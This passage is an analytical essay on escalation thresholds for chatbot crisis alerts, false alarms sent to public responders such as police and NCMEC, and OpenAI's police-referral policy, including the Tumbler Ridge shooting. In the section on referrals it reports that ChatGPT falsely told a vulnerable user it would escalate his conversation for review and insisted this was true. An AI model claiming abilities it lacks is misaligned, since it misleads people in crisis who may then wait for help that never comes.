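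Hospitals also restrict access when specialist units are full. Freeman and colleagues cite research in which emergency patients were less likely to get an intensive-care bed when the unit was crowded, and patients already there were more likely to be discharged early. Patients affected by the crowding were more likely to need readmission to intensive care. A threshold that rises with the queue can therefore harm the people it excludes, even if it does more good overall.

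### Help at noon and none at 3 a.m.

Suppose the company has six reviewers on duty during the day and two at night. If conversations arrive at a steady rate, the day team could open every alert with at least a 2.5% chance of being an emergency, but the night team could open only those with at least about a 12% chance. A reviewer would open an alert with an 8% chance if it came in at noon but not at 3 a.m., even though the user was in the same danger.

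Defenders of a changing threshold can point out that a fixed one doesn't treat these users equally either. At night it would still escalate the conversation, but the alert might wait for hours behind others, so the two users would get very different help. This is a good reply when the queue is due to chance, but a much weaker one when the company's own rota caused it.

The uneven rota is also inefficient. With four reviewers at all hours, the company would catch about 75 emergencies a day instead of 72, using the same number of staff hours. A reviewer moved from day to night would review alerts with a 12% chance of being real instead of alerts with a 2.5% chance. The best rota therefore keeps the threshold roughly equal around the clock, which fairness also requires. A company that serves several countries should check the threshold by time zone as well, because users in one country may always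 write when the fewest reviewers are at work.

Even a good rota leaves unexpected rushes, and several measures can limit how much they affect any one person.

The company could guarantee a review for any alert that scores 3.5 or more. A score of 3.5 corresponds to a 31% chance of an emergency. Only about three alerts an hour score that high, so a single reviewer could keep up, although the average wait would be about 48 minutes. With four reviewers, the thresholds in the earlier table would not rise to 3.5 until about 37 alerts were waiting, so the guarantee would rarely change a decision. But it would keep a full queue from causing every alert to be refused, as it does in the KTH model.

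**Surge staff.** With a fifth reviewer on call, the team could clear a backlog of ten in about 80 minutes instead of almost three hours. On-call staff are useful only if they can start before the rush is over. The maternity unit tries to add staff when patients outnumber midwives. Its senior doctors are on site from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and on call at other times, so even in an ordinary hospital the help available changes somewhat at night.

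**Overflow to another team.** The 988 line reroutes calls that a local centre doesn't answer in time. Two chatbot companies could take each other's excess alerts if their busy hours differed, but each would have to show its users' private conversations to the other's employees. The arrangement would also fail after a celebrity's suicide, when both would be busy at once.

If a long queue leads the system to hold back a conversation with a 6% chance of being an emergency, the system can keep it on a list for a reviewer to open when the queue clears. Many users will have left by then, but those still writing would get help later rather than not at all.

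**Rules published in advance.** The company could publish the steps of its threshold and the level at which a case always goes to a human, then report how many hours it spent at each step. Users could then see how often the service fell short, and a tired shift manager would not have to improvise a threshold. Researchers detected the change in the midwives' decisions only by analysing thousands of births. Publishing the rules could lead some people to exaggerate to reach a human, though someone desperate enough to do that may well need one.

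These measures don't remove all the unfairness, because someone whose conversation scores just below the threshold during a rush still loses a chance of help through bad luck. That seems acceptable if everyone faces similar odds and the alternative is that more people in danger wait longer, but not if the same people miss out every night.

### When a disaster justifies a lower standard

Disaster medicine has the most developed account of when a service may give people less than they would normally receive. Doctors usually do the best they can for the patient in front of them. When there are too few beds or surgeons for everyone, that approach favours whoever arrives first, and more people may die as a result. Doctors then aim to do the most good for all the patients together, which can mean withholding treatment from someone who would have received it the day before.

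In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, issued guidance on these crisis standards of care. It distinguished three stages. In conventional care, a hospital works normally. In contingency care, it uses different staff, spaces or supplies but tries to keep results for patients about the same. A hospital accepts worse care for some patients only in crisis care, after the other options have run out. The institute also asked for standards that were fair, open to the public and proportionate to the shortage.

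For the chatbot company, contingency care would mean calling in a fifth reviewer or using another team, and crisis care would mean raising the threshold. Raising the threshold is free and takes effect at once, while extra staff cost money, so a company with no rule about the order will be tempted to raise the threshold first.

The justification also depends on the shortage being exceptional. If a news event doubles the number of alerts in an hour, the company couldn't reasonably have kept enough reviewers on hand for it. But a queue that forms every evening at 6 results from a staffing decision, and the company can't defend it by comparing itself to a hospital after an earthquake. A simple safeguard would limit how many hours a month the threshold may stay above its normal level before the company has to hire more reviewers.

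### What to tell someone when no human is free

When a conversation reaches the normal threshold while every reviewer is busy, the worst answer the chatbot can give is to falsely say that a person is reading the conversation or will join it in a moment. A user who believes this may wait instead of calling a crisis line or waking a friend.

If the user has asked for a human, the chatbot should say plainly that nobody is available yet and give a realistic wait, which is about 40 minutes with ten alerts in the queue. It should then suggest help that doesn't depend on the company's reviewers: the emergency number for immediate danger, a crisis line, and a person the user trusts. In the United States, calling 988 would usually be a better suggestion than texting it, because GAO's figures show much longer waits for texts in some months.

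Some users never asked for a human and don't know that the system considered escalating their conversation. Telling them that their case ranked too low for review would be cruel, and they could take it to mean that they aren't in real danger. The chatbot can give them the same phone numbers without mentioning the queue. The company's general terms should still explain that reviewers read only some conversations, so that users who hear nothing don't assume someone is watching over them.

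The chatbot should also keep talking. It can ask whether the user is alone and whether they have already hurt themselves, and the detector can score each reply as it arrives. If the user then mentions having taken pills, their score should pass the level at which cases are always escalated, and they should move to the front of the queue. If they stop replying after such a message, a reviewer should open the conversation next.

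## Sending alarms to responders paid for by others

The chatbot company could shorten its reviewers' queue without hiring anyone by sending alerts straight to the local emergency line, which taxpayers fund. If the company misses an emergency, the user's family may sue. If it sends a false alarm, it wastes the time of a dispatcher and perhaps two police officers, but the company pays nothing. The company therefore has a reason to set its threshold lower than the emergency line would. Chatbot companies that refer some users to the police, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, have this incentive now, and police forces encountered the same problem decades ago with burglar alarms.

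### Why the sender's threshold is too low

If the company counts all the harm of a false alarm, its cost ratio is 49, its threshold is 2%, and its detector produces about 530 alerts a day. Suppose the company sends its alerts directly to the emergency line and counts only the tenth of the harm that it bears itself. Its ratio rises to 490 and its threshold falls to 0.2%. The emergency line would then get about 2,630 alerts a day, and the detector would catch 94 emergencies instead of 81. Calculated with the full ratio of 49, the net benefit falls from 72 to 42 a day, even if the line has enough staff to answer every alert.

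It usually doesn't, and several senders can overload a responder even though each one behaves reasonably. Suppose a county emergency line has four call-takers who spend 15 minutes on each case, so it can finish at most 384 cases a day, the same as the chatbot's reviewers. It gets 200 ordinary calls a day. Five companies then each start sending it 40 alarms a day.

| Companies sending alarms | Cases a day | Mean wait |
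|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5 minutes |
| 1 | 240 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 280 | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 320 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 360 | 52 minutes |
| 5 | 400 | grows without end |

Each company could honestly study its alarms against the line's usual traffic and find that they add less than two minutes to the wait. But once a fifth company joins, the queue never clears, even though that company sends no more alarms than the first did.

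One company does little good by cutting its alarms alone. The mean wait would be 10 minutes if all five companies halved their alarms, but would still eventually reach almost six hours if only one did. That company would also miss more emergencies than its competitors. Each company therefore has a reason to hold off until the others cut their alarms.

### Burglar alarms in Salt Lake City

A home burglar alarm usually alerts a monitoring company, which phones the house and calls the police if nobody answers with the right code. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020) report in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* that alarms make up 10% to 20% of calls to US police and that 94% to 99% of them are false. A response usually takes two officers about 20 minutes.

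Salt Lake City used to allow each alarm owner four free false alarms a year and charge $100 for each one after that. A response cost the police about $60, so an owner with four false alarms received $240 of free police time, which households without alarms helped to pay for. According to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001), the average response to an alarm took up to 40 minutes, by which time a burglar would usually have gone, and officers were becoming complacent.

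From December 2000, the city required someone to confirm a break-in at the scene before police would come. Alarm companies began sending private guards, typically for $35 a visit. If a guard found signs of a break-in, police treated the call as top priority instead of low priority. Police still responded to panic, robbery and duress alarms without waiting for confirmation.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2015 |
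|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police responses to alarms | 9,439 | 898 | 803 | 307 |
| Responses to real alarms | 64 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Minutes from dispatch to arrival, top-priority calls | 12:04 | 11:12 | 5:32 | 5:53 |
| Burglaries | 2,169 | 2,209 | 2,512 | 2,018 |

Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of similar cities that had no such rule. They estimated that the rule was associated with 87% fewer alarm responses and 26% fewer burglaries, though they do not claim that it caused the drop in burglaries. The drop in alarm responses is hard to doubt, but the burglary estimate is much less certain because burglaries rose in the first two years, the researchers had only nine cities for comparison, and other statistical models gave reductions of 7% to 23%.

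The faster response to urgent calls is also hard to interpret, because alarm responses fell by 90% in 2001 but responses to top-priority calls got much faster only in 2002. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adapt. Something else may have helped, though the number of patrol officers fell from 239 to 198 in the rule's first year, which should have slowed responses.

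Police attended 64 real alarms in the year before the rule and five in the year after. Once a guard confirmed a break-in, police may have recorded it as a burglary in progress instead of an alarm, in which case the drop would reflect only a change in how calls were recorded. But these figures can't show how many real burglaries got a slower response or none, which a city considering the rule would most want to know.

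Elsewhere, false alarms reported to police fell by 97% over two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, which rarely imposed fines and let officers answer unverified alarms in quiet periods. Broomfield's approach is sensible if its officers have time to spare, for the same reason that the chatbot's threshold can fall when its queue is empty.

Only 33 North American communities had adopted verification by the time of the study, partly because the financial losses were concentrated among alarm owners while the gains were small and widely spread. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that the change left the average alarm owner in Salt Lake City about $103 a year worse off and a household without an alarm about $9 better off. New alarm permits fell by 62%. The alarm industry had run a full-page newspaper advertisement against the rule, while the people who stood to gain $9 were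 far more numerous but had little reason to organise.

### Crash alerts from ski slopes

In September 2022 Apple released the iPhone 14, which can detect a severe car crash and call the emergency services. The phone first sounds a warning and calls only if the owner doesn't respond within 20 seconds, as MacRumors' *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023) explains. That winter, many skiers' falls falsely triggered crash detection on phones and watches.

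Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash alerts in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The January alerts averaged about 17 a day for a team of two call-takers, who tried to call each person back and often got no answer. Ski patrollers then had to go to the coordinates and look. In nearby Pitkin County, none of the 15 to 20 automated calls a day was a real emergency on the slopes, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*. Dispatchers answered calls in order of arrival, so the false ones delayed help for other callers.

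A detector can seem almost perfect to its owner and still send responders many false calls. Suppose 20,000 people ski in a county each day, each carrying a device that makes one false call per 1,000 days of skiing. Someone who skis ten days a year would cause one false call a century, while the county would get 20 a day.

The 20-second warning is the sender's check against false alarms, but it often fails on ski slopes because a skier may not notice a phone in a zipped pocket. The phone treats silence as a sign of danger, so responders get false calls from ski resorts, where most silent people are fine. A longer countdown would prevent some of these calls, but it would also delay help for every unconscious driver.

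Apple released a software update in November 2022, but MacRumors (2022) reports that the problem continued into late December. Apple told Pitkin County that another fix would come in early 2023. The counties' figures stop before then, so we can't tell from them whether it worked. Apple could raise the threshold only when the phone is on a ski slope, or those alerts could go to the ski patrol, who end up checking many of them anyway. Neither change would slow the response to car crashes.

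### Child-abuse tips that police can't sort

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and 21.3 million in 2025 according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

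Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that platforms have an incentive to report too much. If an employee sees an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17, reporting it has almost no downside for the platform. Failing to report a picture that turns out to show a child could have led to a public scandal and, at the time, a $300,000 fine.

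However, the law doesn't require platforms to look for this material, so a platform can also protect itself by not looking. The messaging app Telegram submitted no reports in 2023. A sender that loses nothing from false alarms sends too many only if someone would blame it for missing a real case.

Police have difficulty with both the volume of reports and the information missing from them. An officer may have two reports that each describe a person uploading one image. One would lead to a child whom the uploader is abusing and the other leads nowhere, but the officer can't tell from the reports which to investigate first. Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. Ranking the queue helps the chatbot's reviewers a great deal, but police can't do it when the sender leaves out the information they need.

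Some of that information would take the platform very little effort to provide. The reporting form has a box for marking images that people share as jokes or in outrage. Police rarely need to pursue these images, but many platforms leave the box blank. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an illustrative morning in which a detective spends 15 minutes closing three reports of the same well-known meme.

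Another omission, not having an employee view a file before reporting it, burdens the police far more. Some US courts require police to get a warrant before opening an unviewed file. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations* says that getting one can take days or weeks. A moderator could have looked at the file in seconds. The platform may have a decent reason for not asking a moderator to look, since viewing such images is traumatic, but its saving is still tiny compared with the delay to the investigation.

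AI has increased both the number of reports and the share that are useless. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. Those reports contained nothing the police could act on. The remaining 400,000 or so were still roughly six times the 2024 total.

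Police also need to know whether an image shows a real child who may need rescuing. Since October 2023 the form has let companies mark files as AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files this way, and the companies labelled just over 11,000.

NCMEC does much of the sorting itself. In 2025 it identified about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent and escalated them to the police. This helps a great deal, but a nonprofit funded mostly with public money is doing work that the senders could have done more cheaply.

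Receivers who can't sort alarms may eventually refuse them. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes testimony from NCMEC's Fallon McNulty, who wrote to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with the police. McNulty said about two-thirds of the specialist police units had declined Meta's tips because of their quality, though the reports had improved in the past two years. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a Meta executive blamed the excess reports on federal reporting law. Both accounts can be true, because the law penalizes failing to report but not sending useless reports.

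New Mexico won $942 million in the case, which concerned the design of Meta's products and what the company had told the public about their safety. The reforms listed in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) include nothing on the quality of tips.

### Software that scans pupils' messages

Many schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of suicide or violence. The alarms go first to counsellors, whom the school pays, and sometimes to the police.

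Suppose a district has 10,000 pupils and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 each school day. If a counsellor spent half an hour on each of the ten false alarms, pupils who had asked for help would lose five hours of counselling time a day. If four of the ten came outside school hours and went to the police, officers would make 720 needless visits in a 180-day school year. Each visit can harm the pupil as well as waste the officers' time, and an essay about a novel in which someone dies could trigger one.

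The school chooses the software and can cancel the contract, unlike the police here or in the other cases. It can ask the vendor for the software's precision in similar schools, and for a higher threshold at night, when alerts go to a police officer who doesn't know the pupil.

These companies can also send poor alarms to outsiders. NCMEC says that more than half of the 2025 reports from each of 12 companies lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. It names Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools, as one of the 12.

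### Checking before sending

Having the sender verify alarms removes the most false ones, but it also does the most direct harm to people in real danger, because they have to wait for the check. Whether they benefit overall depends on how overloaded the receiver is.

Suppose a tenth of the alarms on the county line are real, and each company adds a five-minute check that removes three-quarters of the false alarms but wrongly discards 5% of the real ones. With all five companies sending, the line would get 264 cases a day instead of 400, and the mean wait would be 5 minutes. Someone in danger would wait about 10 minutes, including the check, instead of joining a queue that never clears. But the checks would discard one of the 20 real emergencies a day before it reached the line.

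If only one company were sending alarms, the same check would shorten the wait on the line from 3 minutes to 2. But people in real danger would get help almost four minutes later than without the check, and the company would still discard 5% of their alarms. A company shouldn't copy a verification rule from an overloaded service to one that answers quickly.

Salt Lake City was in the first situation. Private guards typically arrive in 6 to 15 minutes, so even if police took another 10, they would reach a confirmed burglary in 16 to 25 minutes, compared with the old average of 40. If police had been arriving in 10 minutes before the rule, waiting for a guard first could have more than doubled the response time. Delay is also more dangerous after an overdose, when the person may die, than during a burglary, when the victim mostly loses property.

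The city's exemption for panic and robbery alarms addresses the most dangerous delays, but it means responding to several hundred alarms a year that are mostly false. It also gives senders a reason to relabel their alarms. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guidance on false alarms recommends special treatment for panic and robbery alarms only if alarm companies may not classify ordinary burglar alarms as duress alarms. A chatbot company with a direct line for "imminent danger" would be similarly tempted to use it for less urgent cases on a busy night.

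Checking an alarm by phone is quicker than sending a guard. In Security Magazine, an alarm-industry representative said phone checks reduce needless police dispatches by as much as 80%. The industry preferred phone checks to on-site verification, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

### Charging for false alarms

A fee makes the sender bear some of the cost and lets it choose how to reduce false alarms. Montgomery County, Maryland, combined fines with registration and stricter checks by alarm companies. The county cut police responses to false alarms by 60% and saved about $6 million a year, according to the US Office of Justice Programs. Seattle's similar programme had about the same effect. Its $115 fee nearly covered the police cost of $123, according to the magazine Governing. Because both places changed several things at once, the effect of the fees alone is unknown.

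A penalty can reduce alarms without making them more accurate. In early 2004, after Los Angeles began to penalise addresses with two false alarms a year, alarm calls fell by 21%, but 96% of those that police attended were still false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*. If these figures are right, police also attended about a fifth fewer real alarms.

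Even a fee that covers the officers' time is too low when the service is busy. On the county line, each of the first company's 40 alarms adds about 12 minutes to the total time cases spend waiting, while each of the fourth company's adds nearly six hours. A fee that rose with the queue would account for these delays. Large companies could manage such a fee, but a homeowner could hardly plan for it.

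The strongest objection is that a fee also discourages true alarms. The law doesn't require platforms to search for child-abuse material, so a platform that had to pay for every useless tip might stop searching. A fee is safer when the sender has a duty to look, or when the sender sells alarms as a product and would lose customers if it stopped sending them. Fees can also give the receiver a financial interest in useless alarms continuing. Montgomery County's programme earned about half a million dollars a year more than it cost.

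### Minimum quality and feedback

A receiver could instead refuse reports that lack essential details, such as a location. Careful senders could comply with little extra work, and the rule would have stopped Amazon's 1.1 million reports. But an incomplete report may be the only evidence that a child is in danger, and police units that declined Meta's tips must have accepted that risk. It might be better to accept incomplete reports at low priority and ask the senders to complete them.

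Publicly naming platforms that send poor reports seems to work well. In 2022, NCMEC listed 36 platforms for which at least 90% of reports were not actionable. An employee of one told Grossman and colleagues that its AI tool had been wrongly flagging many files and reporting them automatically. NCMEC had already raised the problem, but so politely that the platform didn't realize how serious it was until it learned it would be listed. Amazon, Grindr and X.AI, all on the 2025 list, sent better reports in early 2026. The first list was unfair to small platforms, since 11 of the 36 had sent six reports or fewer. NCMEC later limited the list to platforms that had sent at least 100 reports.

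Senders also need to know which of their alarms were useful. NCMEC's system lets police record the outcome of each report, but they rarely do, because filling in the form leaves less time for the next case. Some platform staff told Grossman and colleagues that they badly wanted this information and would change their priorities if they had it. Recording outcomes for a sample of alarms, such as one in 50, would take the receiver little time and still give a large sender a good estimate of its precision. It would not provide any information about the emergencies the sender missed.

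US constitutional law limits both remedies for child-abuse tips. Platforms may search their users' files without a warrant because they are private companies acting voluntarily. If NCMEC or the police told them what to search for and report, a court could treat them as government agents and exclude the evidence at trial. Grossman and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent group publish guidance on which details to include in tips. OpenAI has proposed including users' prompts in reports about AI-generated material, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*.

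Feedback alone doesn't change the sender's incentives. A company that learns 99% of its alarms are false may keep sending them because they still cost it nothing.

### Agreeing on a limit

The receiver and its senders could agree on how many alarms each may send. If the county line can accept 300 cases a day and gets 200 ordinary calls, the five companies can send 100 alarms a day between them. Giving each company 20 would be simple but wasteful. The best split, like the best rota for the chatbot's reviewers, keeps the probability threshold equal, here across companies. The line could work towards this by checking a sample of each company's lowest-ranked alarms and shifting some of the allowance to companies whose sampled alarms are more often real.

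A real emergency may arrive after a sender has used up its places. Blackstone and colleagues mention a severe version of such a limit in Cobb County, Georgia, where police put more than 3,000 homes with repeated false alarms on a list and stopped responding to their alarms. Police would then ignore the alarm even if a burglar had broken in. A limit should therefore apply only to borderline cases, with a separate route for the most urgent ones and regular checks that senders aren't misusing that route.

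The chatbot company could agree on a limit with its crisis line before sending any cases. But if the line couldn't accept every emergency the reviewers confirm, the company couldn't defend holding back the rest, because a reviewer already believes those people are in danger. It would have to pay for more counsellors or find a second service to take them.

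## Deciding when a chatbot company alerts police or family

When reviewers at a chatbot company confirm an emergency that they can't resolve by messaging the user, they have to decide whether to tell the police or someone in the user's life. Telling someone may prevent a death, but it may also send officers to the home of a person who was only venting. OpenAI has published the steps it follows in such cases. It once banned a user's account without telling police, and eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting. OpenAI has said that it would now report that account.

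### From a flag to a police referral

In April 2026, OpenAI described using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files to look for possible violations of its rules. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. Staff investigate a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, rating the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

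"Credible" refers to how likely a threat is to be carried out, and "imminent" to how soon. Requiring both makes sense if someone will look again at a threat that is credible but not yet imminent. But once the company bans a user, it can't see what they write next, at least on that account. A company that requires imminence therefore needs a plan for credible threats that aren't yet imminent, such as watching for new accounts or referring the case to a local service that can act more slowly than the police.

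A referral to the police needs stronger evidence than a ban does, because OpenAI can't undo a police visit. Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI can restore the account if it made a mistake.

ChatGPT can't start this process itself, although it has told a user that it could. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the conversations of a man whom ChatGPT had persuaded that the world's fate was in his hands. When he tried to report its behaviour, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI, and insisted this was true when questioned. According to Futurism, ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and has no access to the system that flags conversations. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the replies so convincing that he briefly wondered whether the company had added the ability.

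### Separate routes for suicide and violence

Whom OpenAI alerts depends on who is in danger and on the user's age.

| Situation | Who gets the alert | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A user threatens other people | Police | The risk is imminent and credible |
| An adult may be at risk of self-harm | A contact the user has named | The user may need extra support |
| A teenager shows possible signs of acute distress | Parents with a linked account | Software and human reviewers both detect the signs |
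| OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence | Parents with a linked account | Automatic since July 2026 |

According to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, OpenAI does not currently report suicidal users to the police because it considers conversations with ChatGPT especially private. ChatGPT instead gives these users local crisis resources and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it tells them to seek emergency help.

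The ratio of benefit to harm can justify this difference. In the earlier example, the reviewer needed a probability of at least 50% to send the emergency services to a suicidal user, because the benefit they added over a live transfer only equalled the harm of a mistaken visit, which was set at 50 wasted reviews. A transfer does much less for the intended victim of an attack, because the attacker may refuse to talk. If sending the police would add a benefit of 450 on the same scale, nine times the harm of a mistaken visit, the threshold falls to 10%.

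Consent also differs between suicide risk and planned attacks. A suicidal adult bears most of the harm from either a missed alert or a false alarm, and may have reasons to refuse a visit. The intended victim of an attack usually has no say in what the company does.

The policy is hardest to defend when a user has already taken an overdose, has named no contact and won't call for help. A reviewer could be almost certain that the user was dying and still be able to offer only advice. The same calculation that counts against sending police at a probability of 20% supports sending an ambulance at 95%.

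Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the conversations. They get only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, by email, text message, push notification or all three. The April account gives no response time for these alerts or for alerts to trusted contacts, so a family can't tell whether a warning would come within minutes or the next morning. A human reviews the case before parents are alerted, so any queue for review adds to their wait.

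The alert for deactivated accounts is newer. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also working on an alert for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. Both alerts depend on a decision about the account, so parents would not be told about a worrying conversation that broke no rule.

Outside testing suggests that the protections for teenagers are unreliable. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that promised guardrails in ChatGPT's teen version weren't working. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published the same month, covers missing alerts to parents.

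An alert may be missing because the software overlooked the message, a reviewer dismissed it, or it was still in the queue. Lowering the threshold would help only in the first case, and it would lengthen the queue. Tests for missing alerts also can't measure how often parents get false ones, and a teenager might stop confiding in anyone after a false alarm.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

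In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian user's account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees believed the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to tell Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. About a dozen people took part in the internal review, Huxiu reports. OpenAI concluded that it could see no credible and imminent planning. It banned the account but did not contact the police.

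On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before killing herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Police said about 25 people were injured (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

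OpenAI's fullest statement is a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account to police. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

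O'Leary dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before the attack. If OpenAI was already applying the looser criteria by then, staff could have rechecked old bans against them and might have reconsidered the June account. The letter doesn't mention such a check. Any company that lowers its referral threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, starting with the most dangerous.

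Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have found a reason to remove guns from the home, or they might have spoken to a teenager who denied everything. A visit in June could also have had no effect by February. But eight months left time for more than one attempt to intervene, which is a good reason not to close a case just because the threat is "not imminent".

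In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The family of a girl who was seriously injured has sued OpenAI for negligence.

One terrible miss doesn't show how many similar accounts the old criteria were right not to refer. Referring every user OpenAI banned for similar messages that year would have been an easy decision if there were ten of them, but if there were 50,000, it would have sent police to tens of thousands of people who were not planning an attack.

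### A report to the FBI in Florida

Also in 2026, OpenAI reported a user, and the police arrested him. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend "by the end of this month". He described waiting for her outside her gym with a gun. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and the company sent two months of his messages to the FBI.

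The FBI passed the messages to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest on 29 May. Detectives compared them with texts he had sent the woman directly and judged the threat credible. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. Berrien reports in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that the judge accepted the plea deal only because the victim had agreed to it, and that the man's lawyer said his client owned no guns.

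Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates the threats to March. If that is right, at least 59 days passed between the first threat and the arrest, and the sheriff's office accounted for about six of them. The deadline the man had set would have passed two months before police came. Neither Huxiu nor Berrien gives the date of OpenAI's report, so it is unclear from their accounts how much of the other seven or eight weeks went to detection, review or the FBI. The man may also have written his most alarming messages late in that period.

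The case is a poor test of the looser criteria. The messages named a target, a time and a method, so they would probably have met the old standard too. The detectives could also check the threat against the texts on the woman's phone, which OpenAI didn't have. Police have much less evidence to check when a flagged user has told nobody else.

A report from a chatbot company can lead to weeks of detention for someone whose guilt is still in dispute. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accuse of telling ChatGPT, over two months, that he planned to murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is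 guilty.

In both cases investigators received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian lawyer has objected to this, with some justification. The same sentence can be a threat, a line of fiction or an answer to a leading question from the chatbot, and the replies may show which. Including them would take the company almost no effort and would help the police prioritize the case, much as complete forms would help them sort tips about child abuse.

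Passing a referral through several agencies also adds delay. A referral that goes from OpenAI to the FBI, then to a foreign ministry and then to local police may wait in a queue at each of the four, and OpenAI's records cover only the wait at OpenAI. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to establish direct contacts with Canadian police, which should remove some of these steps.

### What 200 referrals can't tell us

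OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports about the Brazilian case and a Florida cyberstalking case. Rijo points out that the company didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals involved.

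Two invented companies could report the same total and perform very differently:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged conversations reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referrals to police | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals that were real threats | 100 | 20 |
| Real threats on the platform | 125 | 1,000 |
| Precision of referrals | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 2% |

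Comparing the number flagged with the number reviewed would show whether the company has enough staff. Police feedback on each referral would give an estimate of precision. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because it depends on threats that nobody flagged. Without these figures, a rise from 200 referrals to 400 would be hard to interpret, because the company might have lowered its threshold, gained users or improved its detector, or more people might have been planning violence.

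Even the share of flags that a human reads is unclear. The April account describes trained staff assessing flagged conversations, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says only that its team "may review flagged content".

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. One former member felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

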